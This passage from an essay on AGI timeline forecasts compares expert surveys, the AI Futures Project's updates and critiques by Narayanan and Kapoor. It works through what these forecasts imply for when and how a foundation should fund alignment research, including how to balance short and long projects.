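A bigger problem is that the 2023 respondents put some probability on years that have now passed. If they gave HLMI about an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, ruling out those years lowers the 34% to (34 − 8) ÷ (100 − 8), or about 28%. But AI has since advanced faster than most experts expected, which is a reason to raise the figure.

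On all three forecasts, the programme will probably finish in time, but it has at least a one in ten chance of being late, and waiting adds to that chance. Suppose that starting now costs $20 million more than starting in 2031, perhaps because some early work will turn out to be useless. On the HLMI forecast, the extra cost is worth paying if finishing in time is worth more than $200 million. The threshold is about $220 million on the panel's forecast and about $790 million on the forecast for full automation. A foundation that values success in the billions should therefore start now whichever forecast it trusts, but one that values it at $400 million should wait if it trusts the forecast for full automation.

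Sarma and colleagues misread the forecast for full automation as including economic deployment. If many respondents made the same mistake, the 34% is a better guide than the 11% to the urgency of alignment work.

The length of the programme matters at least as much as the choice of survey. On the HLMI forecast, three years of work ending in 2029 would have about a 14% chance of finishing after HLMI arrives. Thirty years of work ending in 2056 would have about a 54% chance, assuming the probability of arrival rises linearly from 50% in 2047 to Adamczewski's 80% in 2110. A foundation that doesn't know whether alignment needs three years or thirty would therefore learn more from a good estimate of how long the work will take than from another survey of AGI dates.

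### Dividing effort between quick and slow projects

The 34% combines the views of respondents who think HLMI is nearly certain by 2039 and others who think it nearly impossible. This disagreement makes no difference to a single decision that nobody can revisit. If the foundation trusts all the respondents equally, the programme is just as likely to be late whether everyone gives HLMI a 34% chance of arriving by then, or 34% of them are certain it will and the rest are certain it won't.

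Because forecasts disagree and the foundation can change course, it has reason to fund both quick and slow projects and review the balance as evidence arrives. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2031, the people who were sure it would come in the late 2020s will have been wrong, and the foundation can move money from quick projects to slow ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what would prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

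In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues for preparing both for superintelligence as early as 2027 and for a later arrival. On this view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than the 2027 date allows, or if it has no fallback should superintelligence take longer.

How to divide the money depends on the forecast and on what each project would achieve. Suppose a three-year project and a 13-year project cost the same, and neither is worth anything if HLMI comes first. On the HLMI forecast, the short project has an 86% chance of finishing in time and the long one 66%. The long project is then the better choice if its results would be worth more than 1.3 times as much (86 ÷ 66). On the other two forecasts, the threshold is 1.25 or lower. Taken at face value, the surveys therefore give a funder little reason to abandon long projects. For someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2029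 and 90% by 2039, the chances of finishing in time would be 50% and 10%, so the long project would need to be worth five times as much.

Some writers think planners should give extra attention to scenarios in which AGI arrives early. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that it is hard to justify confidence that AI won't rapidly accelerate its own development, so the reasonable course is to act as if the risk is significant. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, and call this possibility "an argument for urgency". They add that planning for the harder scenario often produces tools that also help in easier ones. This seems right for a method of monitoring AI agents, for example, which a laboratory could use in 2028 and improve until 2040, but it is less convincing for a method that works only on the current type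 of language model.

Concentrating on early arrival also has drawbacks. A new branch of theory may need ten years and a generation of doctoral students, and a funder who cancels it after one alarming month can't easily restart it. Staff who treat 2027 as a deadline may exhaust themselves by 2030, when AGI may not have arrived and their work may still matter. The size of these drawbacks is hard to estimate, but a foundation can limit them by promising not to withdraw funding from its long projects.

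Forecasters may also lose credibility if people remember an early date and it passes without the forecast coming true. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues named *AI 2027* (2025), their detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, after the year they then thought most likely. Their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note explaining this "to prevent misunderstandings", but many people will have seen only the title. So far the scenario has held up fairly well. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, and that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, whereas the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion at that point.

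### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology).

They consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use records of similar cases. Detectives in stories deduce the odds from a reliable model of what is going on. Forecasters who have neither can point to their own record. But no past event closely resembles extinction by AI, and no theory predicts it. A good record doesn't help much either, because being excellent at forecasting elections wouldn't make someone's prediction that aliens will land this year believable.

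Forecasters' accuracy is even harder to judge when events are rare. A forecaster who gives the true probability of every event, but never goes below 1%, would exaggerate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to reliably tell this forecaster from one who always gives the true probability. They also point to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament, where the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%.

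Combining such guesses doesn't help if most of the forecasters share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys in which researchers poll their peers and publish only aggregate numbers. They also make the political objection that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that a guess of 5% by some experts is a poor reason.

Only part of this applies to AGI dates. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is feasible and useful to forecast AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a track record. Narayanan himself co-wrote the report by Murphy and colleagues on the expert panel. A 34% chance is also not a rare event, so people who often give 34% to things that happen 5% of the time will soon have a poor track record.

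AGI is unlike any earlier milestone, forecasts of it take decades to check, and vague definitions make them hard to use for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant very little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. The surveys use definitions that are demanding enough to matter, but nobody is sure how respondents understood them.

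Grace answers this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, without naming Narayanan and Kapoor. Grace argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing about the future, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on a guess about how large its benefits and harms will be. Without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, and says the best response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

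That is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the surveys altogether, but a weaker one to the point about government, because even the best available guess may not be good enough to justify restricting what people may do.

The two sides disagree less about alignment research than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the probabilities in public policy, and say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a foundation. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Funding alignment research probably meets that standard, because it would also make ordinary products more reliable, but halting AI development would not. One reader of their essay replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, so governments should check that their policies would be adequate in that case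 too.

Planners can use probabilities without knowing them exactly. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends other tools for handling uncertainty about catastrophic risks from AI. One simple approach is to ask how high the chance of early arrival would have to be to change the decision. If a foundation would start its programme if the chance were above 5%, it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 11% or 34%.

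### Forecasts from individuals and models in late 2026

A foundation making this decision in December 2026 could also consult much newer forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly publishes its members' forecasts, which combine models with their own judgement. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially slowed development. With such a system, roughly speaking, an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

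The main reason for such early dates was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

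Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether the projection allowed for uncertainty about the model's settings. Extrapolating from AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work put it in mid-2028. The agreement between these methods offers limited reassurance, because much of the evidence comes from one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of progress there were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

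Forecasts like these can be updated within weeks of new evidence, while the large surveys take months or years to appear. The forecasts can also change a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' dates had barely changed. The jump came three months later. A foundation could not complete a 13-year programme if it redesigned the programme after every update.

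Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In the same conversation, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will trigger an explosive acceleration of its own development within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could make AI research many orders of magnitude more efficient without more computing power. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they could.

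| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, under four set conditions | 50% by 2033 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Conference authors | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
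| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AI beats very good professionals in every office job | 50% by about 2057 |
| Conference authors | October 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from differences between the milestones. The AI Futures Project's milestone covers one occupation, and a company could reach it with a system that it never sells and that is very expensive to run. The panel's milestone requires a system on the market that can do every kind of office work at no more than five times the human cost, and the conference survey's milestones also include physical work. An AI that designs better AI in 2027 might still be unable to rewire a house in 2035. Erdil's phrase sounds most like full automation of labour, but Erdil's date is 76 years earlier than the conference survey's date for that milestone.

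Forecasts also differ on when AI research will be automated relative to other work. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI research will be among the first jobs automated, and that this will speed up everything else. The conference authors expected machines to replace AI researchers later than they expected HLMI. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk (Narayanan, 2026), takes a position between the two. Narayanan takes the possibility of AI improving itself seriously, but argues that no laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work.

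The deadline for alignment research is the last point at which it can still affect the outcome. Mowshowitz calls this the point of no return and distinguishes it from the date when AI gains any particular ability. If AI that automates AI research soon leads to systems people can't control, the deadline could come decades before machines can do every job, and all three survey figures in the programme example are too low. If developers can still correct their systems long after AI research is automated, the surveys' milestones may be closer to the deadline, or even come before it.

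The newer forecasts therefore change which work looks urgent. By Erdil's median forecast, a programme that ends in 2039 has nearly a 50% chance of being late, so the foundation should start it immediately and add some quicker projects. By the AI Futures Project's forecast, the programme would end about twelve years too late, and starting it promptly would hardly help. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or deliberately pace frontier development, while Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

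The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for help developing technical and governance tools to slow down. Such tools would greatly help projects that take a long time. If an international agreement delayed HLMI by five years, the chance that it arrives before the foundation finishes in 2039 would fall from 34% to 24%, about the same reduction as if the foundation had started in 2021.
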